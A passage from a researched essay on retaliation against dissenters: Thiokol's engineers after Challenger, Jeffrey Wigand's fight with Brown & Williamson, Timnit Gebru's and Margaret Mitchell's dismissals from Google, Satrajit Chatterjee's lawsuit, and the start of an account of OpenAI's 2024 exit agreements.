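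Shuttles began flying again in 1988 with the new joints, which worked until the program ended in 2011. McDonald called the redesign "the best therapy in the world".

Colleagues at Thiokol still resented McDonald after he was restored to a good job, The Salt Lake Tribune reports, and his career stalled once public attention had moved on. During the 1990s the company gave him make-work such as assessing the environmental effects of rockets. He still retired in 2001 as vice president and technical director for advanced technology programs, after 42 years with the company, so the Los Angeles Times went too far when it wrote that his disclosures had destroyed his career. After retiring, he wrote a book about the disaster and gave talks on ethics and decision-making.

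### Why their careers diverged

McDonald, who told the Rogers Commission he had directed the shuttle rocket motor project since March 1984, far outranked Boisjoly, a staff engineer. His rank did not protect him at first, and he had more to lose. Thiokol took away his post and his staff, while Boisjoly kept a job with a respectable title. Thompson, a supervisor, had also argued against the launch and testified, but Boisjoly told the commission that Thompson's assignment had not changed. Rank probably mattered more in the recovery. As a former project director, McDonald was a plausible choice to lead the redesign, and appointing him was a very visible way for Thiokol to satisfy Congress.

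Political protection explains why Thiokol changed course, but it covered both men, so it doesn't explain why they ended up so differently. Rogers defended them together, and the threat to Thiokol's contracts applied to any engineer it punished for speaking. Thiokol announced that it had restored Boisjoly's contact with NASA, too. Politicians could make the company restore an engineer's duties, but they couldn't make his colleagues talk to him. The protection also seems to have weakened over time, judging by what happened to McDonald in the 1990s.

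There is better evidence that Boisjoly's health suffered. He alleged in his lawsuit that post-traumatic stress disorder and depression had disabled him, and he qualified for disability pay. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to retaliation, because he blamed both the disaster and the company's conduct in his complaint. On 19 February, about a month before his isolation began, he wept in front of the NPR reporter and said he was "so torn up inside" he could hardly talk. The deaths alone had affected him badly, and the hostility at work added to his distress.

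McDonald was willing to stay, while Boisjoly was not and could not have led a redesign from sick leave. This does not mean that McDonald was tougher, because staying would have meant something different for each of them. By the summer of 1986, McDonald had a task force to run, while Boisjoly believed that his own restoration existed mainly in a press release. The record suggests that pressure from Congress gave both men a chance to resume their work, but that McDonald's chance was much better and Boisjoly was by then too ill to take his. Two cases cannot show how common either outcome is.

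### The people who failed to stop it

Ebeling kept working on the seals after the accident. He suffered for the next thirty years, but little of this had to do with retaliation. On the morning of the launch, he had beaten his hands on the dashboard and told his daughter, who also worked at Thiokol, that everyone on board was going to die. They watched the launch together at the plant, and he wept when the shuttle broke apart. Three weeks later he told NPR, "I should have done more."

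Ebeling testified on 2 May 1986 that he had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping rocket motors until it fixed the seals, but that he had not told the right people or put it in those words in writing. Boisjoly recalled Ebeling saying two or three times a week in the last months of 1985 that shipments should stop. Brian Russell, who had worked under Ebeling, regretted for forty years that he had not told NASA during the prelaunch teleconference that some of Thiokol's people still opposed launching.

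Boisjoly did not share this guilt. He said in 1987 that he could have done nothing more, because the engineers had been talking to the people with the power to stop the launch. Ethics Alarms' *Ethics Quiz* (2016) rejected this as comforting but untrue, arguing that men so sure of a disaster were obliged to go further. The commission's findings partly support each side. The NASA managers on the call could have halted the launch by passing on the engineers' objections, but they did not, and the officials who made the final decision never learned of them. One more phone call might therefore have made a difference. But the engineers did not know that the managers had not passed on the warning, and McDonald told Congress that he had been sure they would.

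In 2016 Ebeling, then 89 and in hospice care, told NPR that God should not have picked him for that job, saying "You picked a loser." Hundreds of listeners wrote to comfort him, as did two people on the teleconference who had not followed the engineers' advice. The two told him that he had done his job and that the decision had not been his. NASA sent a statement praising people like him for having the courage to speak up, and he clapped when the reporter read it to him. He died three weeks later, at peace, according to his family.

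## Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco company Brown and Williamson

Brown & Williamson had already fired Jeffrey Wigand when he publicly accused it of lying about nicotine, so it could not sideline him as Thiokol had sidelined its engineers. He had headed research at the company, then the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States, until March 1993. After he recorded a television interview in 1995, Brown & Williamson sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and its investigators compiled about 500 pages on his private life, which the company gave to the press. An employer can use lawsuits and personal attacks long after a dissenter has left, and both can do harm even if no court rules and the accusations turn out to be weak.

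### The dismissal

Wigand, a biochemist, had worked in health care and biotechnology for nearly 20 years when he joined Brown & Williamson in Louisville, Kentucky, on 1 January 1989. He earned $300,000 a year and had a staff of 243, according to *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996), a magazine profile that was the basis of the 1999 film *The Insider*. Wigand said that he took the job to develop a safer cigarette and that the company then dropped the project.

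Wigand also said that a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells, had rewritten the minutes of a scientific meeting to remove talk of safer cigarettes. Wells denied this and testified that the chief executive had asked Wigand to revise them. The decisive dispute, in Wigand's view, was over coumarin, a sweet flavoring in the company's pipe tobacco. In 1992 he read a government report with evidence that coumarin caused cancer in animals, and wanted it removed immediately. By his account, the company's president, Thomas Sandefur, refused because sales would suffer. Sandefur became chief executive in January 1993, and the company fired Wigand on 24 March.

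Lautenberg (1996), in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*, a speech to the US Senate, reprinted the transcript of the interview that CBS eventually broadcast. In the interview, Wigand said the company's stated reasons for firing him were poor communication skills and poor performance. Lawyers for the company and Sandefur called his accounts of their conversations absolutely false.

Wigand's appraisals in the company's personnel records were good for three years and bad in the fourth, when he was arguing about additives. This pattern is consistent with retaliation for his internal objections, but he also seems to have been hard to work with. Brenner saw him lose his temper many times, and a senior executive had warned Wigand in the summer of 1992, before the coumarin dispute came to a head. The head of a medical-device company told Time that he had demanded Wigand's resignation in 1987 for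 abusing staff. Wigand's lawyer replied that Wigand had blown the whistle on that company's claims for a product, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated the device and found nothing improper. Another former colleague called Wigand impatient but never abusive.

### Health cover in exchange for silence

After his dismissal, Wigand complained about his severance terms to a friend at Brown & Williamson, who repeated the remarks to his former boss. The company sued him in September 1993 for breaking the secrecy clause in his employment contract. It also stopped his severance pay and his family's health insurance. His daughter Rachel had spina bifida, a birth defect of the spine, and needed expensive daily care.

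To get the money and the health cover back, Wigand signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. Brenner described it as so broad that discussing anything about the company could break it. A family with a sick child feels the loss of health cover at once, while damages at the end of a long lawsuit are a distant and uncertain threat. The company had made his health cover depend on his silence, much as OpenAI's exit agreements later did with vested equity.

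The company lost this hold on Wigand when his severance package ran out in March 1995. Until then, he had been telling a CBS producer that he could not talk about Brown & Williamson. Shepard (1996), in *Fighting Back*, an article in the *American Journalism Review*, reported that Wigand decided to talk after the company stopped providing health insurance. Wigand thought the 1993 lawsuit had been a mistake even from the company's point of view, and told Brenner that he would probably have found a new job and gone away if the company had left him alone. He said this in hindsight, but he had been looking for corporate work at the time.

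### From secret adviser to public dissenter

In February 1994, Lowell Bergman, a producer at the CBS investigative program *60 Minutes*, asked Wigand to interpret leaked papers from another tobacco company, Philip Morris, about cigarettes less likely to start fires. CBS paid Wigand $12,000 for the work, and he and Bergman agreed not to discuss Brown & Williamson.

That spring Wigand watched Sandefur and six other tobacco executives testify to Congress, where Sandefur said he believed nicotine was not addictive. Investigators from Congress and the FDA were already approaching Wigand, and he says he told Brown & Williamson's lawyers that Congress had contacted him. He then met secretly with David Kessler, the head of the FDA, and explained how manufacturers used chemistry to strengthen nicotine's effect, according to the documentary series Frontline.

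Wigand also knew which documents the FDA should ask for. Tobacco companies commonly answered broad requests with truckloads of documents, and his help allowed the agency to make narrower ones. Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand* credits him with helping the FDA obtain thousands of pages of evidence by the end of summer 1994. By then he was a whistleblower but not yet a public dissenter, because the FDA had promised to protect his identity.

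In June 1995 Wigand reviewed internal Brown & Williamson documents that a paralegal had taken from a law firm, and saw research that he said the company had kept from him. In August he told the CBS correspondent Mike Wallace in an interview that the company regarded cigarettes as a device for delivering nicotine, that it used ammonia compounds to speed up absorption, and that Sandefur had lied to Congress. CBS had promised not to broadcast the interview without Wigand's permission. He wanted to have a lawyer and be out of Louisville before it aired.

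### Why CBS held back the interview

On 12 September 1995, CBS's chief lawyer, Ellen Kaden, warned the program's staff about tortious interference, a civil wrong in which an outsider persuades someone to break a contract. The injured party can sue the outsider for damages, and Brown & Williamson could argue that CBS had persuaded Wigand to break his confidentiality agreement.

A broadcaster can defend itself against a libel claim by showing that its report was true, but truth helps much less against a claim of tortious interference, because a person can break a promise of secrecy by telling the truth. Wigand's secrecy agreement therefore put pressure on a television network that had never signed it.

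Media lawyers disagreed about whether CBS was being prudent or timid. One told Shepard that no such claim had ever succeeded against the press after publication. Several others thought CBS was at risk only if it had given Wigand something of value to talk. *The Wall Street Journal* then revealed that CBS had paid him the consulting fee and promised to protect him financially if Brown and Williamson sued for libel. The fee was for work on Philip Morris, but a plaintiff could have argued that both the fee and the promise were inducements to talk.

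CBS also had business reasons to avoid a lawsuit. It was about to merge with Westinghouse, and several executives involved in the decision, including Kaden, stood to make more than $1 million each from the merger. ABC had just settled a libel suit by apologizing to Philip Morris and agreeing to pay about $15 million of the tobacco company's legal fees. CBS said the merger played no part in its decision, and there is no good way to separate these motives from the legal one.

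On 12 November *60 Minutes* ran a tobacco story without its interview with Wigand. Five days later the New York *Daily News*, which had obtained a draft transcript, published his name and allegations. This exposed him before he was ready and without the public support that a broadcast might have brought. CBS agreed to cover the financial consequences for him.

### The suit and the deposition

Brown & Williamson sued Wigand on 21 November 1995 for fraud, theft and breach of contract. The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995) reported the allegation that he had given "competitively sensitive" information to *60 Minutes*. A Kentucky court ordered him not to disclose company information during the case. The order was more useful to the company than damages, because Wigand, by then a schoolteacher, could never have repaid what his testimony might cost it.

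Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, was suing the tobacco industry for the cost of treating sick smokers and had subpoenaed Wigand. If Wigand testified, he risked punishment in Kentucky for contempt of court. One of his lawyers reportedly asked whether he knew he could go to jail when he got home. About 15 tobacco lawyers were waiting at the courthouse in Pascagoula, betting that he would not come. He arrived very late and gave his deposition (sworn testimony outside a trial).

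The Kentucky Court of Appeals upheld the gag order on Wigand at the end of November, and the company announced a contempt hearing for 26 January. In early December the state's Supreme Court suspended the order and agreed to hear his appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995). Brenner described Wigand as under a restraining order in January, so some restriction evidently remained or returned. In March a federal judge let him testify to a grand jury without first briefing the company.

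*The Wall Street Journal* published extracts from the sealed deposition on 26 January 1996. With the main allegations in print, CBS had much less reason to hold back, and it broadcast the interview on 4 February. Brown & Williamson subpoenaed Wallace and other *60 Minutes* journalists that month but had not made CBS a defendant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CBS Rebuts Tobacco Firm Claim*.

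Wigand could not have paid for this fight himself. Before the lawsuit, he had told Bergman that he had no money, and he worried about losing his house. *A Life Seriously Damaged by Smoking* (Kralev, 2000) reported that CBS paid his legal bills. Richard Scruggs, a lawyer working on Mississippi's case, represented him without charge and hired investigators to answer the attacks on him. Most dissenters don't get such help, because they aren't important to a television network's story or a state's lawsuit. Brown & Williamson criticized the support, saying that CBS could not report fairly on a man whose losses it had agreed to cover, and the company's spokesman called Wigand a paid mercenary.

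### The dossier

In late November 1995, one of Brown & Williamson's lawyers recommended hiring an investigator, Terry Lenzner, and a public relations man, John Scanlon. Lenzner's firm was to gather material that would damage Wigand's credibility with the Justice Department, which was investigating whether tobacco executives had lied to Congress. Scanlon took the accusations against Wigand to journalists, many of whom he knew socially.

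Investigators even approached Wigand's old friends. According to Time's *Tobacco Blues*, two private detectives told the wife of Carl Alfarano, who had worked with Wigand in the 1980s, that they wanted her husband's help with a "personality sketch" of Wigand. Wigand later said the dossier cost $8.2 million, but he is the only source for that figure.

The dossier had headings for unlawful activity, false claims for lost or damaged property, lies on his résumés, lies under oath and mental illness. Some entries were petty. Investigators noted that he once returned a damaged knife to its manufacturer, and they accused him of falsely claiming $95.20 for dry cleaning.

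A Louisville television station broadcast some of the accusations in January 1996, surprising Wigand's students and colleagues. A reporter at the city's main newspaper received an anonymous tip, suspected it came from the tobacco industry, and investigated before publishing anything. The company then gave the whole dossier, which nobody there had checked for accuracy, to *The Wall Street Journal*, apparently to counter the deposition.

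The *Journal* checked the dossier on Wigand and reported on 1 February that "scanty or contradictory evidence" supported many of the serious allegations. It found others "demonstrably untrue", including the claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. Scruggs's investigator had spent seven hours taking the *Journal*'s reporter through the charges, so Wigand's side also influenced the coverage, but the newspaper did its own research too. Gordon Smith, a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, told *60 Minutes* that the *Journal* was wrong and that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies.

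At least one of the accusations was based on a real event. Police charged Wigand with shoplifting a bottle of liquor worth about $10. He admitted leaving the shop with it in his pocket, but said he had been distracted by a threat against his children two days earlier and had not meant to steal it. The case ended without a ruling on his guilt.

The charge of domestic violence was more serious. Wigand said that his wife, Lucretia, hit him with a wooden coat hanger, and that he chased her and called the police. She said that he was drunk, took her keys, ripped a telephone cord out of the wall and smashed her nose with his palm. Brenner dates the fight to October 1994 and Time to 1993. The earlier year fits better with Brenner's remark that negotiating the confidentiality agreement was straining the couple, because the company had sued in September 1993. A lawyer told Brenner that Wigand then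 spent four days in a clinic having his drinking evaluated. The dossier described this as a two-week hospital stay for anger.

Neither incident bears on what Brown & Williamson knew about nicotine. Wigand's contradictory testimony was more relevant. He had told a Justice Department lawyer under oath that a safe cigarette was impossible and that, as far as he knew, the company had never committed fraud. He later explained that he was still bound by the severance agreement at the time, and claimed he had followed the advice of the company's legal department. If so, the company was calling him a liar for an answer that its own contract and lawyers had encouraged. Still, his explanation amounts to admitting that his earlier testimony was not candid.

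When Brenner asked Scanlon about spreading the accusations, he called Wigand "an incredible witness" and asked why the company wouldn't try to discredit him. A company is entitled to test a damaging witness's honesty in cross-examination, where questions must be relevant and the witness can answer. Scanlon instead offered reporters unflattering stories about Wigand, whom he had never met. By the spring of 1996 the Justice Department was investigating Scanlon and the company for possible witness intimidation.

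The campaign failed partly because other evidence supported Wigand's main claims. The documents the paralegal had copied, which University of California scientists had analyzed in a medical journal, showed that Brown & Williamson and its parent had known for decades that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. This evidence did not depend on Wigand's credibility. His credibility mattered more for his account of what Sandefur had told him in private, where it was one man's word against another's.

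### The threats

Wigand reported two threatening phone calls in April 1994. Reading from his diary on *60 Minutes*, he said that a man had told him to leave tobacco alone or his children would be hurt. He began carrying a handgun. In January 1996 he reported a written death threat and a bullet in his mailbox. Two former Secret Service agents became his bodyguards, and the school where he taught posted a guard at his classroom door after it also received threats.

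Nobody has established who made the threats against Wigand. The FBI seized his computer under a warrant. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hollywood and Big Tobacco collide*, the warrant showed that local agents believed he had made the threats himself, perhaps so that CBS would keep providing security. Brenner wrote that there was no evidence for this and that the agent had sought the warrant after an argument with Wigand. Roger Ebert's review of *The Insider* mentioned that Wigand's former wife also believed he had planted the bullet himself.

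Wigand rejected the suspicion in the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand goes on the record about ‘The Insider’*. He said that the FBI's Washington office had contradicted the Louisville agents, and that neither it nor another expert had found anything on his computer linked to the threat. He is the only source for this. A search warrant shows only what agents suspected, so the question remains open.

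The evidence that Brown & Williamson was behind the threats is also weak. According to Reel American History, a Lehigh University teaching site, the company's chairman, Nick Brookes, denied sending threatening messages or putting a bullet in Wigand's mailbox. Wigand told *60 Minutes* that he did not know where the calls came from. He later said one had come from the company's office tower, but acknowledged he could not prove a link between the threats and his telling the company about his contact with Congress.

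### Pay, family and health

Wigand lost his $300,000-a-year job at Brown and Williamson in 1993, before he had helped the FDA or spoken in public. In January 1995, seven months before the interview, he began teaching at a public high school in Louisville for about $30,000 a year. Frontline lists the $300,000 job among the things he lost by blowing the whistle, but the fall in pay can count as a consequence of dissent only if the company fired him for objecting internally, which it denied.

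Wigand's dissent probably made it harder for him to return to corporate research. Soon after his dismissal, a Chicago recruiter nearly found him a lucrative job, and he was surprised when no other offer followed. His lawyer negotiated a letter from Brown & Williamson praising his technical knowledge, but the company otherwise refused to act as a reference. This does not amount to blacklisting, and his time in the tobacco industry may also have hurt his prospects. Before he joined, friends had warned him that health care companies would not take back a tobacco executive.

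Lucretia Wigand asked her husband to leave the house after the bullet appeared, and he hid in a hotel under another name. She had also filed for divorce that month, which he learned from a lawyer's letter that their daughter Rachel, then nine, had told him to open. By then the family depended on Lucretia's job at a department store for Rachel's health insurance. The couple divorced in April 1997, and Lucretia later moved to Texas with their two daughters.

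It is hard to say how much of this the dispute caused. *60 Minutes* reported that Lucretia's divorce filing cited spousal abuse, but she and Wigand both told Brenner that the violent episode had played no part in the divorce, and they blamed Brown & Williamson for the strain on their marriage. Wigand said in 2000 that a good marriage would have survived. Kralev's article from that year mistakenly calls his eldest daughter Rachel; the eldest was Gretchen, the child of his first marriage.

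The pressure also affected Wigand's health. He started drinking again after the dismissal, and by 1994 he was having "three fingers of booze" every night. When he learned in December 1995 that a reporter had the accusations about his marriage, he shut himself in his bedroom for 16 hours, and Scruggs feared he would break down.

### After the settlement

Brown & Williamson dropped its suit against Wigand as a condition of the tobacco industry's agreement with about 40 states on 20 June 1997. Frontline called Wigand's deposition the most important evidence to emerge from inside the industry, so the states had good reason to protect him. They were also negotiating over far more money than the company could ever have won from him. As at BART, a settlement ended the case before a court could decide the main legal question, which here was whether a company can enforce a confidentiality agreement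 against someone who reveals a danger to public health.

Teaching suited Wigand. His principal once found him standing on a table, juggling golf balls while he explained the physics of motion. By his own account, he earned a master's degree in teaching and was teacher of the year for his school district and Kentucky in 1996. He eventually left the state because, he said, he had no peace there. In 1998 he founded Smoke-Free Kids, a charity in South Carolina that teaches children about tobacco. He has also lectured widely and advised governments and the World Health Organization on tobacco policy.

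In early 1996, Wigand told Time "I don't know yet" when asked whether whistleblowing had been worth it. He later wrote in *"The Insider" Frequently Asked Questions*, on his website, that he would do it again "in a New York minute". By then the lawsuit had ended and he had built a second career, which may have made the answer easier.

The personal attacks continued after the lawsuit. Wigand remained a likely witness in other suits against the tobacco industry. In May 1999, according to The Clarion-Ledger (1999), a Brown & Williamson lawyer wanted to question him in one of them about payments from a lawyer who had represented the plaintiffs. Ten years later he returned to Kentucky to talk about tobacco regulation at Transylvania University (2009).

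## Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Google, 2020 to 2021

On 2 December 2020, Google ended the employment of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its research team on the ethics of artificial intelligence, during a dispute over a paper she wanted to publish. Google says she resigned. Eleven weeks later it dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving company files. Gebru's paper reviewed research that was already public, so unlike Wigand, she was not trying to reveal a company secret. The dispute was about whether Google's employees could put their names on the paper.

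Google's researchers publish many papers, but the company reviews them before they go to outside conferences and journals. Researchers can therefore get into trouble over a paper before they have publicly contradicted the company. The company can also object to the paper's quality without saying whether its conclusions are unwelcome.

Employers don't always object to research that criticizes their products. In February 2018, when Gebru worked for Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, published evidence that facial-analysis software from several companies, including Microsoft, was highly inaccurate for Black women. Gebru had given her bosses little warning. A product manager questioned her about the study, and then her lab advertised the press coverage on its homepage. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a *Wired* investigation, reports these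 events and notes that Microsoft kept its research division relatively separate from the business.

### The paper

Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017, and Gebru joined her in September 2018. Two years later Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can then produce text. Google already used one, called BERT, in its search engine. Mitchell, three other Google researchers and one of Bender's graduate students joined the project. They called the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" because they thought such a model repeats language without knowing what it implies, as a parrot does.

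The draft described four risks, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020):

- Training takes a lot of electricity. The draft cited an estimate that one unusually expensive method produced 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. The estimate for BERT was under one ton.
- The training text comes from the internet, so it includes racist and sexist language and underrepresents people who are less often online. There is also too much of it for anyone to check.
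- Work on these models draws effort away from systems that might actually understand language, or that could learn from smaller and better-chosen collections of text.
- Fluent text can mislead people. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and he was arrested.

The paper reported no new experiments and cited 128 sources. Mitchell expected readers to find it boring. Language models have since become far more capable than the parrot comparison suggests, which weakens the third argument but not the complaints about energy and unchecked data.

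### The order to withdraw it

Gebru's managers knew about the paper early on. In the autumn of 2020, she described it to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, who replied that he would learn from reading it. In late November, however, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered her to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. By Gebru's account, the listed faults included that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and the document contained no specific suggestions for changes. She spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, asking how she could revise the paper. In response, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or remove Google's name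 from it.

Dean gave Google's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper for review one day before the conference deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He also said the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru told colleagues that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had notified the public relations and policy staff before she wrote it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

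Dean's criticisms don't explain why Google wouldn't let the authors revise the paper, though he may well have believed them. Authors can easily add missing citations, and Bender said she was open to doing so. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper. But Google's demand left Bender and her student free to publish without their Google co-authors, so the company was refusing to be associated with the paper rather than trying to suppress it entirely. An employer can have reasons for doing this that a conference would not consider.

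### Resignation or dismissal

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to make sure her team was stable. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women in her division and their allies. In it she accused Google of silencing marginalized people, told readers to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference, and suggested looking for ways to pressure the company from outside.

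The next evening, while Gebru was on holiday in Texas, one of her staff wrote to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia, who rejected the conditions and said that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed. Kacholia added that parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Dean told staff that Google had accepted Gebru's "decision to resign", but Gebru said Google had fired her. The two sides agree on most of the facts: she offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them and ended her employment immediately. Vice reported that Bengio had not known of any resignation, and that California law treats workers as fired if they say they will leave on a certain date and the employer ends the job at once. Gebru had not set a date, so that rule does not fit her case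 exactly. Still, "dismissed" describes what happened better than "resigned", because Google decided when she left and cited an email she had sent to colleagues as a reason, which it would not have needed if it were only accepting a resignation.

Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why Gebru's resistance led so quickly to her removal. One Google employee told him research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with teams that had closer ties to Google's products. Gebru had also spent two years criticizing the company's treatment of women and Black employees, and one researcher called her behavior "very far outside the norm". Google said managers had been guarded about their feedback on the paper partly because they feared she would circulate it.

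These explanations are compatible, but the law would treat them differently. The paper contained no allegations of lawbreaking, so whistleblower statutes would probably not have covered it. Her complaints about discrimination were more likely to be protected.

### Mitchell's files

After Gebru's departure, Mitchell wrote a script to search her company email for notes she had kept about incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its network. It told Fortune (2021) that its systems had detected an account that had taken thousands of files and shared them with several external accounts.

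Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, after a month's suspension. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes the company's statement that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". She had also criticized its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on Twitter in January.

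Both accounts could be true. Mitchell may have moved files because she was collecting evidence of discrimination, and Google may have been quicker to punish a critic than another employee. Taking her own notes about how Google had treated her would be much easier to defend than taking colleagues' private data, but the public statements do not show how much of each the files contained.

### What it cost them

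Both women lost their jobs and the team of about a dozen people they had built together. They also lost their influence over Google's products. Their team had helped Google limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, even though competitors were selling broader services. Gebru received job offers but told Simonite that she could not imagine working in the industry again soon, so any fall in her income was partly her own choice.

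Strangers harassed Gebru online. The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google* describes a two-month campaign by a small group. Two of its most prominent members were Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor at Bender's university, and Michael Lissack, a former Wall Street whistleblower. They called her work "advocacy disguised as science" and said that she had made Google a toxic place to work. Anonymous accounts joined in, and Gebru suspected that many were fakes set up to harass her. The Daily Dot reported that Lissack had tweeted about 2,000 times since joining Twitter the month before, almost always about this dispute, and that Twitter had then suspended his account. Domingos and Gebru each accused the other of being obsessed. Much of the criticism was about Gebru herself rather than the paper, which Domingos and Lissack were entitled to criticize. There is no sign that Google organized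 the campaign, whereas Brown & Williamson had organized the attacks on Wigand.

Gebru's main legal trouble came before the dispute over the paper. She and a colleague had warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After the researcher left Google, his lawyers wrote to the company accusing the two women of defamation. Google's lawyers advised the women to hire their own lawyers, who then told Google that it had a duty to represent its employees. The women heard no more about it, but the exchange was expensive. Mitchell also hired lawyers when Google dismissed her. Google does not appear to have sued either woman, so their legal exposure was much smaller than Wigand's.

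### New work

By June 2021 Gebru was raising money for an independent research institute. She launched it on 2 December, exactly a year after leaving Google, with funding from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies how AI affects marginalized people. Two of her former colleagues, Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, left Google to join it. In September 2026 she won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel", for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026).

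Gebru still criticizes the industry. In Democracy Now!'s October 2026 interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she said that technology executives market unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She also thinks claims that AI threatens human existence are overblown, so she disagrees with many of the researchers who later left AI companies over safety.

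Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, hired Mitchell in 2021, and in 2025 she was its chief ethics scientist. She and Gebru both returned to the kind of work they had done at Google, without the years of exclusion that Boisjoly described. But they were already well known when they left, and the publicity made them better known, advantages that a junior researcher in the same dispute could not have counted on.

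### The people who supported them

The paper's other Google authors were more cautious. Bender asked MIT Technology Review not to name them, for fear of repercussions, and said that she herself was protected by tenure. The paper appeared in 2021 with four named authors, including Gebru and Mitchell, who was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had openly protested Gebru's dismissal by signing a letter, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. The letter called it "a retaliatory firing", according to TechTarget. Gebru's team also wrote to Pichai to demand an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment, but Google did not take her back. Pichai had already sent staff a message acknowledging that Gebru had left unhappily. The Next Web reported that she objected to it for portraying her as an "angry Black woman".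 Signing the letter was much safer than protesting alone, because it would have been hard for Google to punish thousands of signatories.

David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over its treatment of Gebru. Bengio left after 14 years, and Apple had hired him by May 2021. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. The conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai. The dispute damaged Google's reputation, as Dean later admitted, but it did not threaten the company's income the way Congress had threatened Thiokol's in 1986. That may be one reason McDonald got his duties back and Gebru did not.

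Google announced changes on 18 February 2021, the day before it dismissed Mitchell, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. Dean apologized for not handling Gebru's departure "with more sensitivity" and said that executives' performance reviews would now consider progress on diversity. He also promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's priorities. A Google source told Simonite that this meant more input from company lawyers, product teams and other experts on sensitive or commercial subjects, whereas Gebru had asked to know who was reviewing her work.

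Some researchers already thought the company interfered too much. Nicholas Carlini complained in a long internal email that Google's lawyers had changed another paper on language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's own technology. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in". The paper was published after Gebru left.

### Satrajit Chatterjee's rebuttal

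Another publication dispute at Google led to a lawsuit. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager whose job included evaluating a chip-design project, challenged a Google paper reporting that AI could design some parts of computer chips better than people. Google let him and several colleagues write a rebuttal, but an internal committee rejected it, according to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)*. The group hoped to take the matter to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, saying only that it had done so "with cause". He sued for wrongful termination and under California's whistleblower law, alleging that Google had fired him for refusing to take part in something illegal. Gebru's paper contained no such accusation. In July 2023 a judge tentatively refused to dismiss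 these claims, Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reported. This meant that Chatterjee had stated a valid legal claim but still had to prove it, and it is unclear how the suit ended. The scientific argument also continued. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a defense of using AI for chip design, calls the skepticism about it "unfounded".

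## OpenAI's departing employees and their equity, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused anyway. OpenAI could use equity to put pressure on people for years after they left, whereas Google had put pressure on Gebru and Mitchell through their jobs. OpenAI dropped the policy within a week of it becoming public.

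### How the exit papers worked

In 2024, OpenAI employees held their stake in the company as "profit participation units", which made up much of their pay. Business Insider reported a base salary of $300,000 and a yearly grant of about $500,000 in units. OpenAI is a private company, so employees couldn't sell their units on a stock exchange. They could sell vested units only in a tender offer, a sale to investors that OpenAI arranged from time to time.

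A clause in the papers employees signed when they joined OpenAI required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days. If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel their equity units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and few new employees gave the clause much thought.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, and so could those who signed and later broke the agreement. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, saw the document and described it in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

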